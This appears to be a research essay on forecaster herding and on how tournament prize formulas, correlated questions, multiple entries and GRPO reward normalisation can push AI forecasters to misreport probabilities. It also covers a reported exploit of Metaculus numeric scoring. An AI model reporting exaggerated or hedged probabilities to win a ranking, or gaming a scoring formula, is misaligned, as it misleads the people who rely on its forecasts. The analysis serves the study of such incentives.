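Stock analysts can lose their jobs for making forecasts far from the consensus. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their positions over inaccurate forecasts and, among equally accurate analysts, over bold ones. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus. The job losses are good evidence of an incentive to herd, but the smaller deviations are weaker evidence that analysts acted on it, because someone with little private information should stay close to the consensus even when reporting honestly.

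Other studies of analysts also found herding. *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) finds strong herding in earnings forecasts after analysts change employers, with no significant overall effect on accuracy. *Do Analysts Herd?* reports that share prices react more when analysts revise recommendations away from the consensus than toward it. Investors seem to find revisions toward the consensus less informative.

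*Do Financial Analysts Herd?* tests for herding using mergers between brokerages, which reduce the number of analysts who forecast a given company's earnings. In the paper's game-theoretic model, a drop in the number of analysts makes forecasts spread out only if analysts want their forecasts to be close to one another. The results strongly support an incentive to herd.

Tests based on forecast errors mostly point the other way. Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) developed a widely used test that averages the share of forecasts above the consensus that turn out too high and the share of forecasts below it that turn out too low. If forecasters are honest, the average should be about 50%. Herding lowers it, because forecasts move less far from the consensus than the evidence warrants, and exaggeration raises it.

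Taking the average guards against surprises that affect every forecaster. An unexpectedly good year for profits makes high forecasts less likely to be too high and low forecasts more likely to be too low, so the two effects roughly cancel. Applied to analysts' earnings forecasts, the test showed anti-herding rather than herding, meaning that analysts overshot the consensus in the direction of their private information.

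Economic forecasters often show the same pattern. Clements (2015), in *Do US macroeconomic forecasters exaggerate their differences?*, applied the test to forecasts of annual growth and inflation and found that forecasters exaggerated their differences at all but the shortest horizon, where they tended to herd. Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann found anti-herding in forecasts of housing starts in Canada, Japan and the United States. In Canada and the United States, stronger anti-herding went with lower accuracy.

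Some researchers look at revisions instead, and count forecasters as herding if they were above the consensus and then lower their forecasts. *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?* (Clements, 2017) shows that common herding tests give false positives when forecasters differ because of noise rather than private information. Someone whose forecast was too high by accident will probably lower it next time without looking at anyone else's. Noise can also make forecasters appear to anti-herd in the error-based test, because a forecast that is high by accident is likely to turn out too high. Apparent anti-herding may therefore be ordinary overconfidence or overreaction to news.

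Whether exchange-rate forecasters appear to herd depends heavily on the test used. Allayioti and Garratt, in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, studied nine currencies from 1995 to 2024, most with an average of 40 to 50 forecasters. Tests based on revisions indicated herding in 86% of cases when they used the current consensus, but in only 44% when they used an earlier one. A test based on forecast errors found neither herding nor anti-herding in 51% of cases, and anti-herding more often than herding in the rest. Allayioti and Garratt conclude that different views, noise and overreaction explain the data better than genuine herding does.

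The findings on career concerns and on anti-herding can both be correct. Newcomers who are unsure of their ability may stay close to the consensus while established forecasters exaggerate their differences from it, and a test that pools the two groups will mostly reflect the larger one. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite Lamont (2002), who found that older forecasters deviate more from the consensus. On balance, the field evidence supports the claim that people whose careers are vulnerable herd, but it does not show that professional forecasters as a whole do.

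### Separating herding from shared information

Forecasters who read the same data should produce similar forecasts even if none of them cares what the others think. Jia, Keppo and Satopää (2023), in *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts*, separate the two causes by using the whole probability distribution that each forecaster reports for a quantity such as inflation. In their model, a forecaster puts weight 1 − r on accuracy and weight r on staying close to the others. If a is the precision of the private signal divided by that of the public information, the centre of the reported distribution puts this weight on the private signal:

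Weight on private signal = (1 − r)a / ((1 − r)a + 1)

With equal precision and r = 0.19, the weight is 0.45 instead of the 0.5 an honest forecaster would use, and the forecast of 55 in the index example becomes 54.5. But an honest forecaster whose signal was 81% as precise as the public information would also use 0.45. Single-number forecasts are therefore not enough to tell which explanation is right, however many forecasters take part.

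The width of the reported distributions helps distinguish between the possible explanations. In the model, honest forecasters with equally good information all report the same width. Forecasters who herd report wider distributions, especially if their signals are far from the public information, because a wide distribution reduces the penalty for being far from the others. In the index example, r = 0.19 raises the reported standard deviation from 7.1 to 7.7 points, and a forecaster with a signal of 80 would report 8.3. This pattern narrows the possible explanations to two when there are many forecasters and one outcome, and to one when there are several outcomes with different amounts of information.

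Jia and colleagues applied the method to surveys by the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. They estimate that forecasters devote about 19% of their effort to being similar to one another. Herding rose from 1999 to 2007, fell sharply during the financial crisis and then rose again until 2019.

The estimate depends on a herding model that does not always fit better than a model of honest reporting. In slides about the work, Satopää, Jia and Keppo (2021) compare the two models' predictions of forecasts left out of the estimation. The herding model did better on 45% of 471 European forecasting tasks and 57% of 232 American ones, although the overall likelihood ratio favoured it in both surveys. The herding model also assumes that everyone forecasting an outcome has equally precise information, which is unlikely to be true.

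Even if forecasters do want their forecasts to be similar, reputation may not be the reason. The Philadelphia survey does not reveal who made which forecast, so an unusual answer should not publicly embarrass anyone. But participants may submit the same numbers they sell to clients, in which case the usual incentives would affect the survey too.

### AI developers and public leaderboards

Applying these models to a company that builds or sells an AI forecaster requires inference. A leaderboard that ranks systems by a proper score resembles the audience that commits in advance to grading errors, and in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, forecasters report honestly to that audience.

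Pressure to move forecasts toward the consensus could return if clients or journalists also looked at individual forecasts. Suppose the crowd puts an event at 90% and an AI system correctly puts it at 70%. The crowd will look better whenever the event happens, which is seven times in ten. A developer that expected people to remember a few conspicuous misses might prefer the system to report 80% or 85%, even though this would worsen the system's expected score.

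The model also applies only if the developer knows no more than its audience about how good the system is. This may be true when a system is new, or when an established one faces an unfamiliar kind of question. But developers can test their systems privately on many questions, and one that knows its system is strong may want to exaggerate instead. Either motive would affect the forecasts only if the developer acted on it, through training, instructions or later adjustment of the forecasts.

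AI systems can agree almost completely without access to one another's answers. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, queried Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek separately to collect daily calls on 24 large US-listed stocks. When all three made a call on the same stock in a calm market, the calls were all "buy" 97% of the time.

For questions about quantities, Jia and colleagues' method could help separate herding from shared information if the systems submit full distributions. It does not apply directly to yes-or-no questions, where a single probability has no separate width to measure.

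## How prize formulas and multiple entries work in AI tournaments

Metaculus divides the prize money in its bot tournaments among many entrants, so a bot that finishes fifth can still earn a useful sum. This weakens the incentives of a winner-take-all contest but does not remove them. Their remaining strength depends mainly on the formula that turns scores into money and on whether the questions' outcomes share a cause.

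### From scores to prize money

Under the rule that Metaculus introduced in March 2024, a forecaster's total is the sum of their peer scores, which compare each forecast with the others on the same question. A skipped question counts as zero. The total sets the ranking, and everyone with a positive total gets a share of the prize:

Prize share = (own total)² ÷ (sum of the squares of all positive totals)

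In *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, Sylvain announced that Metaculus forecasters with negative total scores would win nothing, and gave the example of a $1,000 contest with 30 questions. The best forecaster averages 40 points a question, totals 1,200 and gets $762. An equally good forecaster who joins halfway totals 600 and gets $190, and one who averages 10 points totals 300 and gets $48. Two others have negative totals and get nothing.

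The old rule used an exponential formula, and in some tournaments one person took more than 90% of the money, so entrants who fell behind early had little reason to continue. But prizes in direct proportion to the total would have given everyone very little.

In *New Tournament Scoring*, Sylvain recalculated the prizes of past tournaments under several formulas to look for something in between. Some formulas use the baseline score, which compares a forecast with a fixed guess (50% on a yes-or-no question) instead of with other forecasters. The exponential formulas multiply a forecaster's average score by a chosen constant before taking the exponential, and a larger constant gives more of the prize money to the leaders. The last column of the table shows how much of the full prize a good forecaster would still get after joining halfway through.

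| Prize in proportion to | Best forecaster's average share | Top ten's average share | Prize kept after joining halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 41% | 61% | 39% |
| Square of baseline total | 12% | 59% | 25% |
| Square of peer total | 21% | 73% | 25% |
| Exponential of baseline average, constant 15 | 26% | 76% | 3% |
| Exponential of peer average, constant 20 | 15% | 40% | 9% |
| Exponential of peer average, constant 30 | 31% | 65% | 3% |

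The exponential formulas that gave the leaders enough prize money left latecomers with almost nothing and penalised skilled latecomers the most. The square of the baseline total spread the money too widely and was sensitive to easy questions. In Sylvain's example, adding five questions that everyone gets right doubles a forecaster's squared baseline total, from 1.44 million to 2.89 million, but leaves the squared peer total unchanged. Metaculus therefore chose the square of the peer total.

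Sylvain's five criteria for choosing a formula did not include truthfulness, but Metaculus describes the rule as "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough independent questions and advises forecasters to report what they believe.

### How squaring changes the best report

The claim can be tested by working out the best report on a single question. Let S be the total that a forecaster expects from all the other questions. Let s1 be the peer score on this question if the event happens, and s0 the peer score if it does not. If the prize is proportional to the squared total, a forecaster with belief p has this expected payoff:

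Expected payoff = p(S + s1)² + (1 − p)(S + s0)²

Raising the report r increases s1 at a rate proportional to 1/r and reduces s0 at a rate proportional to 1/(1 − r). At the best report the two effects balance:

p(S + s1)/r = (1 − p)(S + s0)/(1 − r)

Rearranging gives the odds that the forecaster should report:

r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × (S + s1)/(S + s0)

Squaring rewards forecasters for exaggerating away from the crowd. The best odds to report are the odds the forecaster believes, multiplied by (S + s1)/(S + s0). This multiplier is 1 only when s1 = s0, which happens when the report matches the crowd (strictly, the average of the rivals' log odds). A forecaster above the crowd scores better if the event happens, so the multiplier is greater than 1 and the best report is higher than the belief. For a forecaster below the crowd, the best report is lower than the belief.

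The reason is that an extra point adds more to a large squared total than to a small one. A forecaster above the crowd will have a larger total if the event happens, so points are worth more then. Luck on other, independent questions does not change this, because it adds the same amount to the expected payoff whatever the forecaster reports.

The table shows the best reports for a forecaster who believes 70%.

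| Expected total from other questions | Best report if the crowd is at 50% | Best report if the crowd is at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 74.4% | 63.2% |
| 1,000 | 72.0% | 66.9% |
| 5,000 | 70.4% | 69.4% |

When the crowd is at 90%, exaggeration moves the report toward 50%. Someone who looked only for overconfident forecasts would miss this exaggeration or mistake it for underconfidence.

The gains from misreporting are very small. With 500 points expected elsewhere and the crowd at 50%, reporting 74.4% instead of 70% raises the expected payoff by about 0.15%. With 5,000 points, the best misreport raises it by roughly one part in a million. The top ten bots in the spring 2026 tournament had totals from 3,750 to 5,442, so for them the claim holds well on independent questions.

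Shorter contests reward more exaggeration. Metaculus's MiniBench has about 60 questions and a $1,000 prize pool. If a bot averages 15 points a question and the squared rule applies, its best report in the same example is about 72%.

The same calculation supports Metaculus's choice of the squared rule over the exponential formulas. If a forecaster in a 100-question tournament believes 70% when the crowd is at 50%, the exponential of the peer average, with a constant of 30, would make 77% their best report, whatever their total. Under the squared rule, a forecaster who averages 20 points per question should report about 71%.

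### Rivals' shares, the cut-off at zero and the value of first place

Forecasters share one prize pool, so each one's prize also depends on the rivals' totals, which the derivation leaves out. If those totals stay fixed, each extra point adds more to a forecaster's prize than the last until the forecaster's share reaches 25%. Beyond that, each point adds less, and the forecaster has a reason to avoid risk by moving toward the crowd. The best forecaster in Sylvain's $1,000 example is well past that threshold, with 76% of the money.

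The leading bots probably had little extra prize money to gain from finishing first rather than second. If the $50,000 pool for spring 2026 had been divided among only the top ten bots, the winner would have received 14.9%, or about $7,450, and the runner-up about $400 less. The actual amounts were probably smaller because bots further down also had positive totals. In a winner-take-all contest with the same pool, the difference between first and second would have been $50,000.

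But the formula covers only the prize money. A developer may value first place at far more than $400 because winning attracts customers, investors or job offers. Such a developer faces much the same incentives as in a winner-take-all contest, even though the prize money is spread widely.

The cut-off at zero matters most for weak bots, which can win money from a lucky result but lose none from a bad one. Suppose totals are roughly normally distributed, and a bot has an expected total of zero with a standard deviation of 300 points. Its expected squared total, counting negative totals as zero, is 45,000. If the bot makes riskier forecasts that lower its expected total to −200 but double the standard deviation, its expected squared total rises to about 102,000, and its expected prize more than doubles even though its forecasts are less accurate.

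Metaculus's minimum prize of $50 gives weak bots another reason to gamble. In a $50,000 tournament, the minimum is 0.1% of the pool, and a bot needed more than 400 points to reach it given the spring 2026 totals. In a $1,000 contest, the minimum is 5% of the pool, so at most 20 entrants can win anything.

The bots' worst numeric forecasts also lower their scores less than the scoring formula implies. Metaculus rejects a numeric forecast that puts little or no probability inside the question's permitted range. If the bot does not submit another forecast, it gets zero for the question instead of a large negative score.

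Another assumption is that the organiser records every outcome correctly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that random errors in the recorded outcomes make it better to avoid extreme probabilities under the log score. If the organiser gets 2% of outcomes wrong, a forecaster who believes 99% does best by reporting about 97%, which is the chance that the question will resolve as "yes". Some of the same researchers earlier found error rates of 1% to 5% when an AI search system determined the outcomes. MiniBench also resolves its questions automatically, and Metaculus expects it to be slightly noisier than the main tournament.

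### Questions that share a cause

Metaculus's claim applies only to independent questions, and many questions about world events are linked. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a system that, in September 2024, forecasts political and economic events for 2025, many of which depend on who wins the American presidential election. An honest forecaster works out each probability under both results and averages them. A forecaster who wants to come first can assume one result and answer every question accordingly. If the guess is right, that forecaster beats the honest one on dozens of questions at once.

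Paleka and colleagues also offer a simple model in which a hidden fair coin determines whether every coin in a long series has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of landing heads. Before the series begins, each flip has a 50% chance of heads. One forecaster honestly reports 50% throughout, one gambler always reports two thirds, and another always reports one third.

The honest forecaster's average log score is −0.69 however the hidden coin lands. The gambler who guessed correctly averages −0.64, and the other gambler averages −0.87. In a long enough series, the honest forecaster almost always finishes second.

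Metaculus's formula would not solve this problem. Converting the log scores into peer scores and then prize shares gives these results for a long series:

| Forecaster | Average peer score if the gambler's guess is right | Average peer score if it is wrong | Expected prize share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecaster | +5.9 (no guess to make) | +5.9 | 14% |
| Each gambler | +14.4 | −20.3 | 43% |

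The gamblers' expected peer scores are negative, yet each expects to win three times as much money as the honest forecaster. Adding more flips does not change this, because all the totals grow in proportion and the prize shares stay the same.

In the formula for the best report, linked questions mean that S is no longer a single number. Let S1 be the total expected from other questions if the event happens, and S0 the total expected if it does not:

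r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × (S1 + s1)/(S0 + s0)

Suppose a forecaster expects to score 2,500 points on other questions if an event happens and 1,500 if it does not. If the forecaster believes the event is 70% likely and the crowd's forecast is 50%, the best report is about 81%. It would be about 71% if the other questions were independent of the event and had the same expected total. Betting on a development in one question therefore increases the incentive to bet on it in others.

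Metaculus reduces this incentive by giving less weight to highly correlated questions, especially those in the same group. Suppose ten questions always resolve the same way and a forecaster expects 5,000 points from the other questions. At full weight, the best report on each of the ten is 74.4%, the same as on a single question for a forecaster who expects 500 points from the others. Giving each of the ten a weight of one tenth brings the best report back to 70.4%.

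When Metaculus recalculated the spring 2026 ranking on the bot-only questions without the weights, the top ten bots stayed the same and only the eighth and tenth swapped places. Weights can correct only for links between questions that the organiser notices in advance. An unexpected war, for example, could affect seemingly unrelated questions about oil prices, elections and airline traffic.

It is unclear whether AI forecasters gamble in this way. Paleka and colleagues note that language models often give inconsistent answers to related questions, which makes it hard for them to bet consistently on one scenario. But a leaderboard can reward such bets even if nobody intends them. When many models with different biases compete, the winner is likely to be one whose bias happened to suit the period, and its score will overstate its ability. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters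 over several separate periods, since a lucky bias is unlikely to help in all of them.

### Several entries from one developer

A developer with several bots can gamble in both directions. In the coin example, someone who entered both gamblers would collect 86% of the prize whichever way the hidden coin landed.

Entering even an exact copy of a bot is profitable under the squared rule. If one bot would earn 10% of the pool, two identical bots would together earn about 18%, because the formula counts the same total twice. The prize formula therefore works only if the organiser also limits entries.

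Extra entries improve the chance of first place if the bots differ. The confidence interval that Metaculus published for GreeneiBot2, the spring 2026 winner, implies a standard deviation of about 540 points in its total. If a developer enters two equally good bots whose totals vary by that much independently of each other, the higher scorer will finish on average about 300 points above either bot's expected total. Bots from one developer probably share much of their luck, however. With a correlation of 0.75, the advantage falls to about 150 points, still roughly the margin by which GreeneiBot2 won.

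Metaculus restricts this practice, though seemingly more tightly for prize money than for the ranking. Its rules for the first bot tournament, in 2024, allowed one bot per person or team, and its general competition rules disqualify anyone who enters more than once. For spring 2026, Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* states the limit as "one prize-eligible bot per user", which seems to let a developer enter additional bots that appear on the leaderboard but cannot win money.

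Two of the top ten bots that season, Preseen-Atlas in second place and Preseen-Chestnut in fifth, probably had the same maker. Astral Codex Ten links Chestnut to the company Preseen, and judging by its name, Atlas is probably Preseen's too. Their average scores were almost identical, at 18.25 and 18.26, but Chestnut finished lower because it answered 228 questions to Atlas's 290. If Preseen made both, it had two chances at first place, which matters when the ranking is used to compare developers. Nothing in the results suggests that Preseen made the bots differ to improve its chance of winning, or that both earned prizes.

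Metaculus enters far more bots than anyone else but does not compete for prize money. In spring 2026 it ran 65, mostly to compare language models using the same prompt. Metaculus reports that one of its bots came first in the first quarter of 2025 and another came second in the next quarter. The best of dozens of entries ranks high partly through luck, so these results are weaker evidence of the models' skill than they would be if Metaculus had entered only one bot each quarter.

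A developer could also enter bots that are meant to lose. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) points out that puppet accounts with bad forecasts improve the relative scores of everyone else who answered the same questions. The owner gains an advantage only on questions that most rivals skipped. Leading bots in FutureEval answer nearly every question, so puppets would raise all their totals by similar amounts and barely affect the ranking.

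Puppets could still change the prizes. Two bots with totals of 1,200 and 600 split the money 80% to 20%. If puppets add 300 points to both totals, the split becomes about 74% to 26%, so the weaker bot gains.

### Older incentive problems

Sempere and Lawsen list puppet accounts among the ways forecasting platforms reward something other than useful forecasts. Their list is about human forecasters on Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, and some of the problems no longer apply to Metaculus's bot tournaments.

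Ranking forecasters by average score rewards them for avoiding hard questions. Someone with an average Brier score of 0.16 should skip any question whose true probability is between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly, because answering would worsen their average. Metaculus avoids this by ranking forecasters on the sum of their scores. In spring 2026, two bots had averages good enough for the top five but finished 21st and 41st because they had answered only 137 and 51 questions.

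Summing scores has the opposite weakness, since forecasters can gain points on questions they know nothing about by repeating the crowd forecast. Sempere and Lawsen report that one of them, then among Metaculus's top 50 forecasters, estimated that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months this way. The strategy works only if forecasters can see the crowd forecast.

The largest distortion in the catalogue came from questions that can end early. On Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, a forecaster's score on a question was an average over the time it was open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks, and the question otherwise stays open for a year and resolves as "no". If the event happens, the forecast from those two weeks determines the whole score. If it does not, that forecast counts for only 2/52 of the score. The best report for the first two weeks is therefore:

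Best report = 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) = 74%

Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw. It had raised the issue during the US government forecasting programme in which it competed, but other participants voted against a correction. Good Judgment's platform for its professional superforecasters uses a proper scoring rule. Metaculus gives a score of zero for the time between an early resolution and the planned closing date, which removes the incentive. Its main bot tournaments avoid the problem by scoring only the forecast in place when a question closes.

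Sempere and Lawsen also simulated contests that reward only the top few places. In one, a forecaster who knew the exact distribution of possible answers competed against 30 others on five numeric questions. Honest reports put that forecaster in the top three 13.5% of the time, and distorting two of the five forecasts raised this to 17.3%. The gain from distorting a single forecast shrank considerably after about ten questions.

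In another simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions, skilled forecasters who moved their most uncertain forecast to 0% or 100% reached the top five most often, while equally skilled honest forecasters did worse than every other group, including the unskilled one. Metaculus's squared prizes reduce the financial reward for such gambles, but not the publicity they can bring.

Competition also discourages forecasters from sharing what they know. Sempere and Lawsen found that eight of Metaculus's ten highest-ranked forecasters had commented on 16% or fewer of the questions they answered. One top-ten forecaster told them that he commented less in tournaments with prize money because sharing was against his interest. FutureEval requires every bot to publish its reasoning with each forecast. Under the 2024 rules, Metaculus hid these comments from rivals until the question closed, so a bot could give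 its reasoning without losing its advantage on that question.

Some bot developers have also exploited the way Metaculus scores numeric forecasts. Many of these forecasts are scored by the height of the submitted probability curve at the true answer. If the answer has to be a whole number, a bot can raise its score without knowing any more about the answer by submitting a curve with a tall spike at each whole number and nothing in between. People have to draw their curves on a screen, so they cannot easily do the same. When Metaculus discovered the technique, it converted the affected questions to a format that removes the advantage. Some developers therefore optimise their bots for the scoring formula as well as for accuracy, although the spikes do not misstate anyone's beliefs.

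## How the incentive to win reaches an AI system

A good ranking can bring developers prize money and customers. The models that produce their forecasts cannot collect either, but a contest can still shape what a model reports. Developers keep the versions of a bot that rank well, training makes a model more likely to repeat answers that received high rewards, and the prompt (the text a model receives with each question) can describe a situation in which looking good matters. The prompt can shape forecasts only if the model responds to that situation, but selection and training can distort them even if neither the model nor its developer intends to be strategic.

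### Keeping the best of many versions

A developer who tests several versions of a bot and keeps the top scorer is running a private winner-take-all contest. Metaculus's squared prizes do not make it less winner-take-all, because the developer keeps only one version. The top score reflects both skill and luck, and luck can raise a version's score more when its scores vary widely.

The standard deviation of about 540 points in GreeneiBot2's spring 2026 total is equivalent to about 32 points on a single question. Over 60 questions, roughly one round of MiniBench, its average score would have a standard deviation of about 4 points. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. So if a developer tests ten equally good versions whose scores vary independently, the winner's average will overstate its ability by about 6 points per question.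 That is more than the gap between the highest and lowest averages among the top ten bots that season. If the versions' scores have a correlation of 0.75, the overstatement is still about 3 points.

Selection can also favour worse versions. Suppose a developer has five cautious versions with an expected score of 15 points per question and five bold ones with an expected score of 13. Over 60 questions, the standard deviation of a version's average score is 4 points if it is cautious and 8 if it is bold. If the versions' scores vary independently, a bold version will come top about two-thirds of the time. Over 300 questions, close to a full season, a bold version will still come top about half the time. The winner's boldness carries over to the next set of questions without its luck. A bold version need not give extreme probabilities, since a consistent bias across linked questions also makes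 scores vary widely.

Developers can get larger samples by testing on questions that have already resolved, but these tests often leak the answers. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo and limited the results to January through September 2024. One result mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced that October. Leaks like this favour versions of a system that move their forecasts close to 0% or 100% because of a single article. These versions will score very well in the test but may do badly on questions that have not yet resolved.

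### What bot developers adjust

Developers' accounts suggest that most of them work on research and calibration rather than on beating particular rivals. Metaculus' *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers* reproduces 37 answers from developers asked what others should learn from their experience in spring 2026. Many concern finding better information, avoiding software failures and reading the resolution rules correctly. None describes adjusting forecasts to suit the developer's leaderboard position or rivals' likely forecasts. This is only weak evidence that nobody does so, because the question asked for advice and a developer with a profitable trick has reason to keep it secret.

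Several developers tried changing the probabilities after the model produced them. One dropped fixed formulas for extremizing and hedging about halfway through the season because both seemed to do more harm than good. Another had come 20th in the autumn with a simple bot, then added extremizing and several other features and fell to about 63rd. A third told the model to assume that 2026 would be more chaotic than the previous two decades. These developers mostly lacked the data to know which changes helped. One reported changing the bot too quickly to tell signal from noise, and planned to run several bots in parallel next time.

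Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* compares survey answers with average peer scores for 42 bots from the same season. Of 33 features, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for the final forecast had the strongest correlation with score, at +0.42. The correlation was −0.30 for extremizing by formula and −0.03 for capping forecasts at a maximum and minimum. No correlation remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The sample over-represents successful bots because Metaculus required prize winners to answer the survey.

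The result for capping contradicts the autumn 2025 survey, in which capping separated the more successful prize winners from the less successful better than any other practice, with a correlation of +0.48, according to Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026*. The two surveys compared different groups, but the reversal shows that it is risky to adopt whichever practice did best last season.

A developer may cap a system's forecasts only to make overconfident probabilities more accurate, but this can look like strategic hedging. For example, replacing every forecast of 99% with 95% raises the average log score if those events happen less than 97.5% of the time, whatever rivals report.

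Developers' choice of model probably matters more than these adjustments. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring results* reports that the ten best-placed developers who answered its survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model for their final forecasts. Few developers seem to have trained models themselves, at least in the early tournaments. Metaculus heard from the developers of 13 bots with positive scores in a fourth-quarter tournament, and only one had done any additional training. For most bots, any effect of training therefore comes from the company that built the underlying model, which probably did not train it with forecasting contests in mind.

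### Training on relative scores

Some researchers and companies train models specifically to forecast. They often use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. For each question, the model generates a group of answers, each with its own reasoning and probability. The training program computes a reward for each answer by scoring it against the known outcome, then subtracts the group's average reward from it. In the standard version, it also divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the answer's "advantage". Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

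The model's answers to a question therefore compete with one another, much as forecasters do under the peer score. Subtracting the average does no harm, for the same reason that the peer score is proper. To see this, suppose the reward is the negative of the Brier score, so that higher is better. Let p be the true probability and r the average report in a group whose reports lie close together. Consider an answer slightly above the average, at r + d. If the event happens, its reward is about 2(1 − r)d above the group's average. If the event does not happen, its reward is about 2rd below. Over many such questions:

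Average advantage = p × 2(1 − r)d − (1 − p) × 2rd = 2d(p − r)

If the reports are below p, higher answers have a positive average advantage, so training pushes the reports up. If they are above p, training pushes them down, so the reports converge to p, the true probability.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes this resting point. If the reports in the group have a standard deviation of s, the rewards have one of about 2(1 − r)s when the event happens and 2rs when it does not. The division therefore cancels the factors (1 − r) and r:

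Average advantage after division = p × d/s − (1 − p) × d/s = (2p − 1)d/s

The push no longer depends on the current report. The table shows the push for an event with a true probability of 70%, when the answer is one percentage point above the group's average and s is also one point.

| Group's average report | Average advantage without division | Average advantage with division |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.004 | +0.4 |
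| 60% | +0.002 | +0.4 |
| 70% | 0 | +0.4 |
| 80% | −0.002 | +0.4 |
| 90% | −0.004 | +0.4 |

Under a Brier reward that encourages honest reports, raising a 90% report slightly loses nine times as much if the event doesn't happen as it gains if the event does. The division makes the gain and the loss equal, so training pushes the report toward the more frequent outcome. A 70% belief moves toward 100% and a 30% belief toward 0%, while a belief of exactly 50% isn't pushed either way. The log score leads to the same formula when the reports are close together. The effect resembles the one-event contest between two forecasters, in which it only matters which side of the rival's report a forecaster is on, except that here the rivals are the model's own alternative answers.

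### Overconfidence from the training method

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found this overconfidence in two experiments that used the log score as the reward. The first used a minimal model and 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each category with its own true probability. The model could report any whole percentage from 1% to 99%. Under standard GRPO, it learned to report 1% for every category with a true probability below 50% and 99% for every category above 50%. Without the division, its reports matched the true probabilities almost exactly.

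The second experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether reducing a particular gene's activity would strongly affect cells. The table compares the two versions of GRPO. Calibration error is the average gap between the reported probabilities and how often the events happened, and accuracy is the share of events for which the model gave the actual outcome a probability above 50%.

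| Experiment | Calibration error with division | Calibration error without division | Accuracy with division | Accuracy without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial questions | 0.239 | 0.002 | 75% | 75% |
| Gene experiments | 0.292 | 0.036 | 67% | 68% |

Two other training methods, which do not divide by the standard deviation, also produced well-calibrated models. Accuracy barely changed, so a developer who checked only whether the model favoured the right outcome would miss the problem. Tracking a proper score would probably reveal it, because in the gene experiment the reward on held-out questions started to fall early in training.

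Bereket and Leskovec explain how the error reinforces itself. The division does little harm while the model's answers are spread evenly across the range. As the answers gather above 50%, rewards vary more when the event does not happen than when it does. The division then shrinks the penalty for misses more than it shrinks the reward for hits, so the answers rise further and the imbalance grows.

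Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extend the analysis to questions with several possible answers. They show that, for large groups, the division makes training aim at a distorted set of probabilities, in which each outcome's true probability is divided by how much the rewards vary when that outcome occurs. For a yes-or-no question with closely grouped reports, this amounts to:

Target odds = true odds × odds currently reported

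If the true probability is 70% and the model reports 70%, the target is 84%. Once the model reports 84%, the target rises to 93%, and once it reports 93%, the target rises to 97%. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the probabilities or shift them from one outcome to another, so standard GRPO does not always cause overconfidence.

This happened in practice when Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight language model, on events from Polymarket, with and without the division. The division steadily worsened both the Brier and the log score, whichever one was the reward, and made the forecasts too extreme. Accuracy again stayed about the same. This is stronger evidence about AI forecasting than the gene experiment, because the questions came from a prediction market and the model had to search for news.

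An overconfident forecast from such a model is therefore not necessarily an attempt to win. Whether the effect occurs in the general-purpose models that most tournament bots use depends on how their developers trained them. One bot developer blamed a poor season on switching to Claude Opus 4.6 and called that model overconfident, but this account does not show what caused any overconfidence.

### Proper scoring rules as rewards

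Removing the division corrects the point where training would eventually settle, but training may end before the model gets there. Two proper scoring rules can then produce models that forecast differently, even though the same report has the best expected score under both. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, using five rules and GRPO without the division. They trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions from the news and tested it on 965 others.

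Besides the Brier and log scores, they used the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the length of the vector formed by the probabilities of the two possible outcomes. The other two rules belong to the beta family, in which the designer chooses where on the probability scale errors matter most. Beta(2,8) puts more weight on errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) puts most of its weight on errors near 50%.

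| Reward in training | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.095 |
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.110 |

All five rewards improved the Brier score, and most of the differences between them are small. The clear exception is Beta(8,8), which left the model almost as badly calibrated as before, probably because it scores reports of 80% and 95% almost the same. An honest report still scores highest, but the penalty for deviating from it at that end of the scale is too small to teach the model much in 200 training steps.

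Turtel and colleagues also estimated how much of each model's improvement came from less systematic bias, more information or less random noise. The Brier reward gave the largest gain in information, and the log reward gave the least noisy forecasts. This contrast held when they repeated the training for those two rewards with three random seeds, but small differences in overall score did not. They used one model and one dataset, and trained only once with each of the other rewards, so the results do not establish which rule is best. The results do show that two training objectives that both reward honest forecasts can leave different patterns of error, which an observer could mistake for different strategies.

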